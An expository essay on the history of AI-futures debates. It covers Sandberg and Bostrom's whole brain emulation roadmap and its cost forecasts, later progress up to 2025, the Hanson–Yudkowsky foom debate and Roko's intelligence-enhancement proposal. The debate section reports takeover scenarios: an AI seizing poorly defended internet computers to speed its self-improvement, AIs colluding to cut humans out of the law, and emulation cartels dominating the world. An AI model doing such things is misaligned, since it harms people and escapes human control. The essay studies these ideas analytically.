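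The poll shows what a small group of experts believed in 2007, when none of them had an emulation to test. Sandberg and Bostrom also considered what could make emulation harder. They thought an emulation would very likely need neurotransmitters and ion channels that nobody had yet discovered, although these should resemble the known ones. They thought it might also need glia, the brain cells that are not neurons, but was very unlikely to need quantum computation.

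### Scanning, interpreting and simulating

The roadmap has three steps, and the first is to scan a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the early methods to destroy the brain. Machines would cut a preserved brain into slices 50 nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and electron microscopes would photograph each slice at a resolution of 5 nanometres, producing more than 10²¹ data points. They calculated that if only a tenth of the brain needed full resolution, 1,000 microscopes with 1,000 beams each could scan it in less than four years. Such microscopes did not exist, but the semiconductor industry was developing multi-beam machines for its own purposes.

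A dead brain has no electrical activity, so the emulation would probably have no memory of the period just before the scan. But some people recover after their brain activity has temporarily stopped, for instance after nearly drowning in very cold water, and they remain the same people. Most of what matters must therefore survive in the brain's structure.

Interpretation turns the images into a model. Software has to align the slices, trace every cell through them, find the synapses (the junctions where neurons signal to one another) and estimate how each part behaves. In 2008 people still did most of the tracing by hand, which took one to two hours per cubic micrometre. At that rate, tracing a 1.4-litre brain would take at least 160 billion years of uninterrupted work. Sandberg and Bostrom expected image-processing software to solve most of this problem.

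Sandberg and Bostrom were less sure that images could show how a neuron or synapse behaves. The shape of a synapse often indicates whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. But "silent" synapses, which lack a particular receptor until stimulation switches them on, look the same as active ones under an electron microscope. Chemical stains might reveal the difference. They called estimating such properties the hardest and least understood part of interpreting the images.

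The last step is to run the model with a simulated body and surroundings, so that it has something to sense and do. Simulating the body and surroundings takes little computing power compared with simulating the brain. The largest detailed neural simulation up to 2006 had 22 million neurons and took more than an hour and a half to compute one second of activity. As was usual at the time, its parameters came from statistical rules rather than a scanned brain, so it mainly tested the computers and gave little evidence about whether emulation would work.

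### When the computers would be powerful enough

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how many operations a second each level of detail would require, and then extended past trends in computing to find the earliest year in which a project could afford the machine. For electrophysiology they assumed 10¹⁵ compartments, or about 10,000 for each neuron. Updating one compartment takes about 10³ operations. The model needs about 10⁴ updates a second, since ion channels open in roughly a tenth of a millisecond. Running one brain at normal speed therefore takes

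10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²² operations a second.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* uses two trends to estimate when a million dollars will buy 10²² operations a second. On the commodity trend, which follows ordinary computers, a million dollars bought about 2.3 × 10¹² operations a second in 2007, and buys ten times as many every 6.4 years. Reaching 10²² takes 9.6 tenfold improvements, or about 61 years, so the date is 2068. On the supercomputer trend, performance grows tenfold every 3.7 years and the date is 2033. A project with $1 billion has a thousand times as much to spend, so it needs three fewer tenfold improvements. That moves the date 19.1 years earlier on the commodity trend, to about 2049, and 11.1 years earlier on the supercomputer trend, to about 2022.

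The same calculation for other levels gives these dates for a budget of $1 million:

| Level of detail | Operations a second | Supercomputer trend | Commodity trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| Spiking network | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| Proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
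| Every single molecule | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

Within the range of detail that most participants favoured, a more detailed emulation delays the date by up to 25 years on the supercomputer trend and 45 years on the commodity trend. The choice of trend matters about as much. A tenfold error in the estimates moves the date by only four to six years, which is why Sandberg and Bostrom accepted very rough numbers.

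The supercomputer dates are probably about seven years too early for a budget of $1 million. They all fit a starting point of 10¹⁵ operations a second in 2008, the speed of Roadrunner, which was the fastest computer in the world that year. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that Roadrunner cost around $100 million. A million dollars bought a hundredth as much computing power, so a million-dollar project would need two more tenfold improvements in computing power per dollar. This moves the electrophysiology date from 2033 to about 2041, and the billion-dollar date from 2022 to about 2030.

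These dates are estimates of when somebody could buy a fast enough computer, regardless of whether anyone will have a brain scan to run on it. They are also based on computing improving at its past rate for decades, which Sandberg and Bostrom knew was doubtful. The semiconductor industry's plans reached only to 2022. Sandberg and Bostrom also expected heat to become a serious problem for very large machines, but hoped that other technologies would replace conventional chips, as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes. The fastest supercomputers have since improved more slowly than the trend. The first to pass 10¹⁸ operations a second on the standard test did so in 2022, three years after the date in the table, and it cost hundreds of times more than a million dollars.

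Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulations should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological models are enough. This holds on the supercomputer trend, even with the correction. On the commodity trend, it barely holds, and only for a billion-dollar project. If emulations need the metabolome, the corrected supercomputer trend puts a $1 million project later, at about 2052.

The figures also give some support to Yudkowsky's point that emulation needs far more computing power than AI. In an appendix, Sandberg and Bostrom collected estimates of how much computing the brain itself does. Bostrom's own, from 1998, was 10¹⁷ operations a second, and several others were lower. An emulation at the level of electrophysiology would need at least 100,000 times as much. If an AI could work as efficiently as the brain, the hardware for it would be affordable 18 to 32 years before the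 hardware for the emulation, though somebody would still have to know how to write the AI.

### How far away emulation was

Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had an advantage over AI as a research goal because it was well defined and extrapolations of existing technology could apparently reach it, whereas AI had no clear measure of how far away success was. For emulation, a researcher in 2008 could say that microscopes had nearly the right resolution but covered far too little tissue, or that computers were too slow by some factor.

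In his talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, Sandberg said that a rough timescale for emulation puts a time limit on AI, since emulation will arrive first if AI researchers take too long. He wanted to test whether a complete emulation would have a mind, and did not claim to know that it would. He also thought that interpreting the scans would take a lot of development.

The advantage is only partial. Researchers can measure progress in scanning and computing, but not how close they are to inferring a neuron's behaviour from its image, because they don't know what the solution looks like. In this respect, interpreting scans is more like developing AI than building a faster computer.

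Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to include this uncertainty. A Monte Carlo model draws the unknown quantities at random many times and counts the results. For each of 100,000 imagined futures, Sandberg drew a level of detail near electrophysiology, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a path for the cost of computing. He assumed that serious work on scanning and interpretation would start within 30 years. Scanning would then take about ten years, give or take ten. He gave neuroscience a much wider spread. Emulation arrives when the slowest of the three is ready:

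*T* = max(*T*<sub>hardware</sub>, *T*<sub>scanning</sub>, *T*<sub>neuroscience</sub>)

The result depends heavily on the curve for computing costs. Sandberg's main version and an earlier one use different historical data, and both assume that improvement eventually levels off. A third version assumes steady exponential improvement.

| Computing costs | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Last to be ready |
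|---|---|---|---|
| Level off, main data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| Level off, older data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | Hardware 32%, neuroscience 51%, scanning 17% |
| Improve exponentially | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Mostly hardware |

The dates are based only on futures in which emulation arrives. Computers never become powerful enough for it in 20% of futures in the main version, or in 51% with the older data. In the main version, emulation has a 2.4% chance of arriving before 2040.

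In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson objected to the assumption that computing costs would level off. In the version he read, they approached a floor by about 2040 and never fell below it, however much money a project had. The exponential version has no floor, but its median date is half a century later. Sandberg explained that a single exponential follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000. Hanson was probably right that the floor is arbitrary, but removing it alone does not bring emulation closer.

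Sandberg advised readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since the model mostly combines his own guesses. He thought neuroscience was the hardest part to estimate. Similar past projects could serve as a guide, but by the time anyone can identify them, it is too late for the estimate to be useful. The model also assumes that the problem of interpretation can be solved.

The strategy for emulation, as well as its date, depends on which step comes last. If computing comes last, people will see emulations of mice and monkeys years before the first human one. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could come suddenly after decades of apparent failure, when computers are already fast enough to run many copies or very fast ones. Hanson's economics of emulation and Salamon and Shulman's later proposal to use emulations as a step towards safe AI both depend on how many copies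 can run and how fast.

### Which step held emulation back

At the end of the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom named raw computing power and money for scanning facilities as the factors most likely to hold emulation back. This fits poorly with their view that estimating the properties of neurons was the hardest and least understood part of interpretation. The explanation may be that they had divided the work into two phases. In the first, which nobody has yet finished, researchers settle the scientific questions on small pieces of brain. In the second, they scale up a method that works, and the likely obstacles are computing power and money.

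Scanning has advanced a great deal since the roadmap. In 2024 researchers published the complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 another collaboration published data on a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with about half a billion synapses, combining the wiring with recordings of neural activity in the living animal. A human brain is more than a million times larger than that piece of cortex. But the basic method of slicing, electron microscopy and automated tracing is close to what Sandberg and Bostrom described. It did not require molecular nanotechnology, which Yudkowsky had thought in 2006 would most probably have to come first.

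The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a better test of whether scanning is enough. It has only 302 neurons, few enough for any modern computer to model, and biologists had mapped their connections by 1986. Sandberg and Bostrom made emulating the worm, or a similarly simple animal, one of their early milestones, and saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate in 2008. They noted that biologists lacked detailed electrical measurements of the worm's neurons, probably because the cells are so small. By 2025, nobody had produced a convincing emulation of the worm. The wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but a model must also include how strongly they affect each other, how they respond over time and how learning changes them.

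Large budgets have not removed this difficulty. The Blue Brain Project began simulating pieces of rodent brain in 2005, and the European Union's Human Brain Project later pursued related goals with about €1 billion over a decade. Both produced useful tools and data, but several of Blue Brain's original goals were harder to reach than its leaders expected.

In May 2023 thirty researchers met near Oxford to reconsider whole brain emulation, partly because some of them hoped faster work on it could reduce the danger from AI. According to the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the organisers knew of no comprehensive evaluation of the field since the roadmap. Sandberg described gradual but significant progress and again named the interpretation of scans as a challenge. Robert McIntyre, of the brain-preservation company Nectome, thought it might be possible to upload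 a human brain within five years, with AI models learning to read the brain's structure. David Dalrymple, then at Oxford, did not think electron microscopy with the usual stains would work and preferred methods that also show the receptors at each synapse. Renaud Jolivet, a neuroscientist at Maastricht, complained that other speakers had overlooked glia. He said glia make up 80% of the cells in the cortex and that the field lacked computational models of what they do.

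Under McIntyre's forecast, a human would be uploaded by 2028. The participants voted for much more modest projects. The winning group, which received $3,000, planned a survey of imaging methods. The second-placed group, which received $2,000, wanted to find the simplest possible set of neurons, upload it and check that its memory had survived.

Two years later, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) published a comprehensive update, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, with contributions from Sandberg, among others. Its executive summary, included in the launch announcement *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, lists three capabilities that an emulation requires: recording the brain's activity, reconstructing its wiring and modelling it digitally. Requiring recordings from living brains is the main departure from the roadmap. Sandberg and Bostrom had hoped to infer most of a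 brain's behaviour from dead tissue, with experiments on living tissue supplying the general rules.

*The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) named the development of tiny probes that could collect large amounts of neural data as one of the two greatest uncertainties.

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude in their online summary of findings, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), that "data is the bottleneck, not hardware or algorithms". Nobody had recorded any organism's whole brain at single-neuron resolution. They consider it increasingly plausible that researchers could faithfully capture brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of fruit flies and bees, potentially within the decade and for a few hundred million dollars at most. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a human about a million times as many.

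Even the wiring is expensive to interpret. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that the images for a complete mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million, and that paying people to correct the automated tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. Better software could sharply reduce the cost of correction, but it would not supply the missing measurements of how the neurons behave.

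So interpretation has been the main limit on progress, if it includes collecting the data needed to turn a wiring diagram into a working model. The strongest evidence is the failure to emulate the worm, which limits on scanning and computing can't explain. Both are also still inadequate for emulating a human brain. Nobody can scan more than a minute fraction of one at the necessary resolution, and a computer that performs 10²² operations a second would still cost far more than a million dollars.

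The roadmap suggests a plausible reason for the slow progress. Sandberg and Bostrom observed that games, business and science would pay for faster computers whether or not anyone wanted emulations. Hardly anyone outside the field needed to process whole brains or deduce the function of every synapse from images, so progress in these areas depended on a few researchers and was the hardest to forecast. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500 people in the world were working directly on brain emulation. AI still lacks a clear measure of how far it is from its goal, a gap Sandberg and Bostrom had noted, but it has attracted far more people and money and advanced much faster. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

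## The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson expected emulations to arrive before AI designed from scratch, and Yudkowsky expected the opposite. In November and December 2008 they argued about it in a long series of posts on their blog, Overcoming Bias. James Miller and Carl Shulman wrote guest posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, and MIRI later published both exchanges as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI's extremely rapid self-improvement.

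Early on, Hanson listed what he thought they agreed on. Both believed that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, and that some people should be thinking about how to make it friendly. They disagreed modestly about whether emulations or hand-coded AI would come first. Their largest disagreement was about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

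Even a 1% chance of losing everything would justify some research on AI goals, and Hanson did not object to such research. Hanson's and Yudkowsky's estimates matter more for deciding what everyone else should do and whether a small group should try to build the first powerful AI itself.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson based his expectations on economic history. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), an article for IEEE Spectrum, he divided the human past into three eras, each with a roughly steady doubling time. For hunting and gathering he used population, which rose from about 10,000 protohumans to about 4 million people in 2 million years. That is between eight and nine doublings of about 230,000 years each, which he rounded to a quarter of a million. For the later eras he used the farming population and estimates of world output.

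| Era | Doubling time | Doublings | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | 9 | |
| Farming | About 900 years | 7 | About 250 times |
| Industry | About 15 years | 10 by 2008 | About 60 times |

If the next jump is about as large as the last two, the new doubling time will lie between

15 years ÷ 250 = 22 days

and

15 years ÷ 60 = 3 months.

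Hanson gave the range as a week to a month, which does not follow from these figures because it would require a speed-up of about 180 to 780 times. His timing is also rough. If the industrial era lasts for 16 doublings, as he thought the era of growing animal brains had, six remained in 2008. At 15 years each, they would end in 2098, but he gave a date of around 2075. If the industrial era lasts for only as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next jump is overdue.

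These errors do little harm to the argument, because an economy that doubles every three months would be about as strange as one that doubles every week. Hanson expected the growth to be broad, with many firms and countries taking part, but also fast. If the next transition resembled the Industrial Revolution, he thought, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear signs, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. This would hardly have felt gradual to anyone living through it, though *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Hanson's AI revolution that way.

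A larger problem is that Hanson had only two reasonably well-documented jumps to extrapolate from, and perhaps two much older and more speculative ones. He himself gave a 25–50% chance that the series would not continue roughly as before.

Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's method because he thought a trend was a poor guide once its causes had changed. Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computing, depended on human engineers who thought at human speed. He expected progress to speed up if minds running a million times faster replaced them, though he would not say by how much. He also found it odd to forecast the same doubling time whatever the next big invention turned out to be. He could believe in a doubling time of about seven years if the invention was a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, but he saw no reason for doubling to take as long as a month if it was an AI that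 redesigned itself. Hanson replied that his estimate was an average over the possible inventions, not a claim that they would all have the same effect.

### An economy of copied workers

Hanson thought that only something that affected the whole economy could cause another jump. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly make manufacturing cheaper, and manufacturing was less than 10% of American output. But wages made up about two thirds of all income in rich countries, so a cheap substitute for skilled human labour would have a large enough effect. He thought copying brains was the best chance of getting one within a century. His nine years of working in AI made him doubt that anyone would soon understand the mind well enough to design one.

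Hanson pictured the tasks in an economy as a landscape, with the tasks people do best on the highest ground and machines as a rising sea. Machines had so far taken over relatively few jobs, and had usually raised the value of the remaining work. But an emulation would be about as good as a person at most tasks, so a small fall in its price could let emulations take over many jobs at once. Growth would then speed up because owners could copy a trained worker much faster than parents can raise one, and because the cost of each copy would fall as quickly as the cost of computing. A growing economy would also spend more on improving computers. His forecast does not require any emulation to be smarter than the person scanned.

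Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, had already worked out what copying would do to wages. He imagined an upload who is a contract lawyer and does not mind whether more people like her exist. She will agree to be copied if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, and the copy can borrow to buy its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. If even a few lawyers think this way and nobody stops them, they will keep making copies until wages in the profession fall to nearly the lowest that any of them will accept. A large share of contract lawyers could then be copies of one person.

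Over many rounds of copying, lenders would favour capable people who value life even when it is hard or short. Hanson expected wages to fall far for ordinary humans as well. Total wealth would still rise, so people who owned shares or property could stop working and keep getting richer. People who had only a salary would depend on some kind of transfer.

### An AI that redesigns itself

Yudkowsky thought that economic growth curves left out the most important change. He argued that throughout history, the process that made improvements had itself stayed nearly the same. Natural selection produced cats, which did not change how natural selection works. Scientists have accumulated much knowledge with much the same brains as the first farmers. Evolution went faster after rare exceptions, such as the evolution of sexual reproduction. An AI that could rewrite its own design would continually improve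 its own ability to make improvements.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he compared this to reinvesting interest. His example was a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. An owner who spends the interest has the same $10,000 after 30 years, but one who can reinvest it at the same rate has about $43,000. In the more general terms of Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008), let *y* be the ability of a system and *m* the return on effort. Then

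constant effort: *y* = *mt*

reinvested gains: *dy*/*dt* = *my*, so that *y* grows as *e*<sup>*mt*</sup>.

Yudkowsky did not think an AI's growth would follow the second equation exactly. He expected it either to peter out, because improvements would stop leading to further improvements, or to accelerate explosively ("FOOM"). A slow, smooth rise would need a law of diminishing returns that happened to be exactly right. A commenter objected that *m* can have any value, so the equation does not separate fast growth from slow growth.

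The objection is correct, so Yudkowsky needed another basis for the line. He argued that people pay too much attention to the narrow range of timescales on which they live. He guessed that an AI that takes off at all will probably do so in fewer than 10¹⁵ sequential operations or more than 10¹⁹. A processor that performs 2 billion operations a second would take about six days to reach the first figure and about 160 years to reach the second. Most outcomes people would call gradual lie between the two.

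But a processor's speed matters only for the work the processor does. Another commenter, Phil, pointed out that humans would do all the early work of improving the AI, possibly for many years, and that the AI would go on relying on the human economy for parts. Until an AI can manage without human researchers and factories, its progress depends on how fast they work.

Yudkowsky also described several ways the speed of an AI's self-improvement could change suddenly. In one example, an AI running on a thousand processors is improving so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. It then gets 10,000 times as much computing power by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet or renting a great many. Even if this makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, the changes will take five years instead of fifty, and each later improvement will benefit from all the new hardware.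 He thought computer hardware had already advanced far beyond anyone's knowledge of how to make computers think, so the first good AI might be very fast from the start. He expected the largest sudden change when an AI understood the theory of AI as well as human researchers do.

Yudkowsky's best evidence that a small change in design can have an enormous effect was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees cannot do what one human can. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he guessed that one improvement in the human line had led to another. He admitted that this only weakly suggested anything about AI, since evolution had millions of years to make many changes. Hanson gave more weight to social life. In 2011 he said that humans had managed to form a working society, and that most animals lack the instincts to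 fit into one.

### Whether one project could pull far ahead

Rapid improvement alone does not give anyone control of the world, because competitors may be improving just as quickly. Hanson began the 2008 debate with this problem. He imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

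Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it, as far as Hanson knew. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals in San Francisco. He foresaw what computers would become years before almost anyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

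Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's tools did too little to improve people's ability to make tools, since the people using them still had ordinary brains. This is a fair answer, but it means the comparison can't support either side's claims about an AI that can improve its own mind.

Hanson thought the size of a lead depends on how well information leaks. Humans left other species far behind because a chimpanzee could not copy a human innovation. Farmers and manufacturers gained much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them. He expected AI to resemble industry, with many groups buying, selling and copying improvements. In 2011 he argued that a project working alone in a basement would need a huge advantage to make up for missing everyone else's improvements. Yudkowsky answered that the AI research of the time did not look like an integrated industry. He expected the first real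 AI to be a one-of-a-kind prototype that used published work.

Hanson thought emulations were the safer case because he could not imagine many different ways of making them. He expected dozens of groups to compete once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He thought the winner might be a year ahead and could become extremely rich, and its country might dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but he did not see how the winner could take over completely.

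Shulman replied that emulations would make it unusually easy to form a cartel. The leading project could scan a few able people who shared an ideology and make millions of copies of them, all with the same aims at first. A government could also test copies for loyalty and regularly replace them from saved versions to keep their values from drifting. The copies could then run its military robots, watch its population and do research at thousands of times human speed. Such a country might extend its control over everyone else without building an AI from scratch.

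By 2011 Hanson had accepted part of this. He said that an emulation that is almost right is useless, but one that works is suddenly as capable as a person. If computing is already cheap when a group gets emulation right, it can make a great many copies at once. Hanson thought this relatively unlikely because he expected computing to be the last technology to be ready. He was more worried about the case where modelling brain cells came last. Cell modelling has held emulation back most so far, so the danger now looks greater than he thought.

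### What each picture recommends

In 1994 Hanson opposed banning or delaying uploads. He argued that some country would develop them anyway. By then computing would be cheaper, and the first few people scanned could fill almost every kind of job with fast, cheap copies of themselves before anyone else had a chance. He therefore wanted to speed up work on uploading, to make the change less sudden and less unequal. He advised people to diversify their assets, since their wages might collapse. If voters demanded political action, he thought taxing uploads and copies to compensate those who would otherwise lose out would be better than a ban.

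He also wanted uploads to live under the same laws and use the same financial institutions as everyone else. He argued that short people do not murder tall people partly because they have tall friends and partly because they could not know which group would be targeted next. In his view, separated groups are more likely to fight, so confining uploads or treating them as property would be dangerous.

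Yudkowsky did not believe the law would protect humans for long. He thought AIs could easily cooperate to cut humans out of the legal system, because they could inspect one another's source code. Hanson replied that economists understand well how selfish creatures cooperate, and that a world economy of such creatures could survive. This does not answer Yudkowsky's worry, because the better AIs are at cooperating with each other, the less they need to include humans. The difference between AIs and humans is also much clearer than the one between short and tall people, so an AI that helped to exclude humans would have less reason to fear being excluded next. The law protects people best if the AIs already want to keep it, so their goals matter in Hanson's world too.

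Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views had opposite implications for secrecy. On Hanson's view, leaks and shared standards keep any one competitor from getting too far ahead, so people who fear a takeover should encourage them. On Yudkowsky's, openness helps careless projects as much as careful ones. He told the 2011 audience, to laughter, that the Singularity Institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs. If Hanson was right, a secret project to build the first Friendly AI would probably fail, and one with a chance of success would be the kind of competitor he thought people should worry about.

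A plan that suits one scenario may therefore do harm in the other. Phil gave an example in his comments on *Hard Takeoff*. Scenario A has a 90% chance of happening, and a certain strategy gives humanity a 1% chance of surviving it. Scenario B has a 10% chance of happening and is survivable unless people adopt that strategy. The strategy adds 0.9 percentage points to humanity's overall chance of survival through A but subtracts 10 through B. Believing that a hard takeoff is the most likely outcome is therefore not enough to justify staking everything on it. Some of Yudkowsky's preferred research avoids this problem, since published work on how to give an AI safe goals would be useful in both scenarios.

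### Returns on reinvestment

Hanson had asked for an argument as detailed as those in economic research on growth. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated the question in that form, as one about the returns on reinvesting intelligence in making more intelligence. He illustrated it with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Such a reaction dies out if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron, is below one, and grows exponentially if *k* is above one.

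Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If prompt neutrons alone had produced the same *k*, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of growth depends on the delay before each return as well as on the size of the return.

Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI:

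- If *k* is below one, there is a "fizzle". Suppose an amount of work *w* improves an AI only by log(*w*). A million units of work then give an improvement of about 13.8 units, and reinvesting those adds only about 0.00001 more.
- If *k* is slightly above one, growth speeds up across the whole economy, because no single AI contributes more than a small part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.
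- If *k* is well above one and the returns come quickly, the first AI to pass the threshold can improve by rewriting its software or getting more computers, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

Yudkowsky favoured the third. His main argument was that human evolution had not needed exponentially more selection for each gain in intelligence, and that people had never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains. But he presented the size of the returns as an open problem and did not expect a precise calculation. He also pointed out that Hanson's equations for an economy of emulations contained no agent smarter than a human, so they could not settle the question either.

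### What has happened since

Hanson later wrote a book about the emulation economy, *The Age of Em* (2016). In 2008 he thought reasonable trends put emulation two to six decades away, or between 2028 and 2068. That forecast has not yet failed, but his belief that AI researchers would take longer looks wrong.

Hanson's view of who would build AI has held up better. The strongest systems come from training very large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, which is far too expensive for a small team in a basement. Several American and Chinese companies have built systems of broadly similar ability. They use many of the same published methods, hire each other's staff and often match a competitor's advance within months. No company has gone from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful in a week, and AI has improved over years in public view.

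Other parts of Hanson's picture fit later developments less well. In 2008 he had some sympathy for Cyc, a project whose staff had spent more than twenty years entering millions of pieces of common sense into a database, mostly by hand. Yudkowsky said he would not fear Cyc even on a computer the size of the Moon. The successful systems acquire their knowledge through general learning methods, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected, though they have needed much more data and computing than he seems to have had in mind. Companies usually train whole models themselves, whereas Hanson had imagined them trading parts of minds with each other. Several companies now keep their best methods secret, and if that continues, their leads over competitors could grow.

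AI companies are similar now, but this cannot show what will happen once AI does most AI research, because Yudkowsky expected the real break only then. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing most of it. By that definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun, because AI companies use their models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. In 2008, Yudkowsky used the term for something much stronger, an AI that understands and redesigns all of itself.

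The share of research that AI does is a poor measure of how close the two are. If AI did three quarters of the work instantly and people did the rest at the old speed, research would go only four times as fast. This is Hanson's point that tasks in an economy depend on one another. As long as a few slow tasks remain, a company with excellent AI researchers will have to wait for people, experiments or chips, and its competitors will have time to catch up. The limit disappears if AI takes over the last quarter too.

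A company also has to train a new model, which can take months, before it benefits from most improvements, and new chip factories take years to build. Like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile, these lags could keep growth slow for a while even if *k* is already above one. Growth would speed up sharply if AI systems found ways to improve without a new training run.

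## The 2009 proposal to raise the intelligence of whole populations

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about machines, but in June 2009 a LessWrong user called Roko proposed changing people instead. In *Intelligence enhancement as existential risk mitigation*, Roko (2009) suggested that the best defence against the many dangers facing humanity might be a cognitive enhancer that everyone could use. Roko was interested in its effect on the average person, and above all on the average voter, whereas Yudkowsky had judged enhancement by the smartest person it could produce.

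### The average voter

Bostrom had already argued for enhancing scientists. In a passage reprinted in Hot Air's *The case for radically enhancing humanity* (2018), he pointed out that nobody would notice a 1% gain in one person's general cognitive performance. But if all of the world's 10 million scientists gained 1%, science would speed up about as much as it would from adding 100,000 more scientists. This assumes that scientific output is proportional to ability, which is a guess.

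Roko thought better political decisions would matter even more than better research. The best way to avert a disaster is often hard to understand, and public debate about it tends to be emotional. He thought simple quantitative arguments were near the limit of what a person with an IQ of 100 can follow. If the average voter gained 15 IQ points, or one standard deviation, politicians would benefit more from good arguments and less from slander.

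Roko's main example was corn ethanol, which the United States had promoted when oil prices rose. He thought voters would have rejected it if they could have calculated how little of the sun's energy ends up in the fuel. He also cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who had found that some charities working in Africa relieve about a thousand times as much suffering per dollar as others. Roko speculated that if donors' average IQ rose from 100 to, say, 140, they would all understand this and give to the best charities, so their money would do a thousand times as much good.

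The charity figure is far too high even on Roko's assumptions, because it is right only if all the money now goes to the worst charities. Suppose donors spread it evenly over charities whose effectiveness runs from 1 to 1,000, with as many between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100 or between 100 and 1,000. The average effectiveness is then

999 ÷ ln(1,000) ≈ 145,

so moving everything to the best charities multiplies the benefit by about seven. An average IQ of 140 is also a very large change, since only about one person in 260 now scores that high.

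The ethanol example has a different weakness. One commenter thought most people could understand the case against ethanol after half an hour on Wikipedia but didn't care enough to look. Another disagreed, after trying to persuade people on Facebook to support more efficient charities. The first view fits a standard argument in economics that voters have little reason to study energy policy, because a single vote almost never decides an election, while corn growers have a strong reason to lobby. Fifteen more IQ points would make the subject easier to study, but voters would still gain almost nothing by studying it.

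### What the correlations could show

Roko returned to the subject within days in *Cascio in The Atlantic, more on cognitive enhancement as existential risk mitigation*. The futurist Jamais Cascio had argued in The Atlantic that humanity could get through its coming crises by becoming smarter, partly through drugs and software. Several critics of Roko's first post had said that people prefer their cherished falsehoods to the truth. Roko replied that smarter people are less willing to believe something absurd, and cited three studies as evidence.

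In the first, Richard Lynn, John Harvey and Helmuth Nyborg compared 137 countries and found a correlation of 0.60 between average IQ and the share of people who do not believe in God. But richer countries tend to have better schools and health care and less religion, so the correlation could arise even if intelligence had no effect on belief. Lynn's national IQ figures are also unreliable, because many came from small or unrepresentative samples and he estimated others from neighbouring countries.

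The second study, by Keith Stanovich and Richard West, supports Roko's critics more than Roko. They found that more intelligent people were better at avoiding some biases, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. But intelligence made little or no difference to many others, including anchoring (being swayed by an irrelevant number), the sunk-cost effect and the tendency to favour one's own side, and some of the biases it doesn't reduce are among the most harmful in politics. Roko acknowledged that intelligence did not help with all biases, and perhaps not with most.

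Sandberg had suggested the third study, in which Heiner Rindermann followed countries over several decades. Let *A* be a country's average education and cognitive ability and *D* a measure of its democracy, each at an earlier date 1 and a later date 2. The method estimates

*D*₂ = *aD*₁ + *bA*₁

*A*₂ = *cA*₁ + *eD*₁

and compares *b* with *e*. Rindermann found that earlier ability predicted later democracy better than the reverse, and better than national income did. This is stronger evidence than a correlation at a single date, but it still can't exclude a common cause that affects test scores first and institutions later. It also does not separate intelligence from schooling. A commenter made a related point about a study of American states whose author had estimated IQ from schoolchildren's reading and mathematics scores. Well-governed states may simply have better schools.

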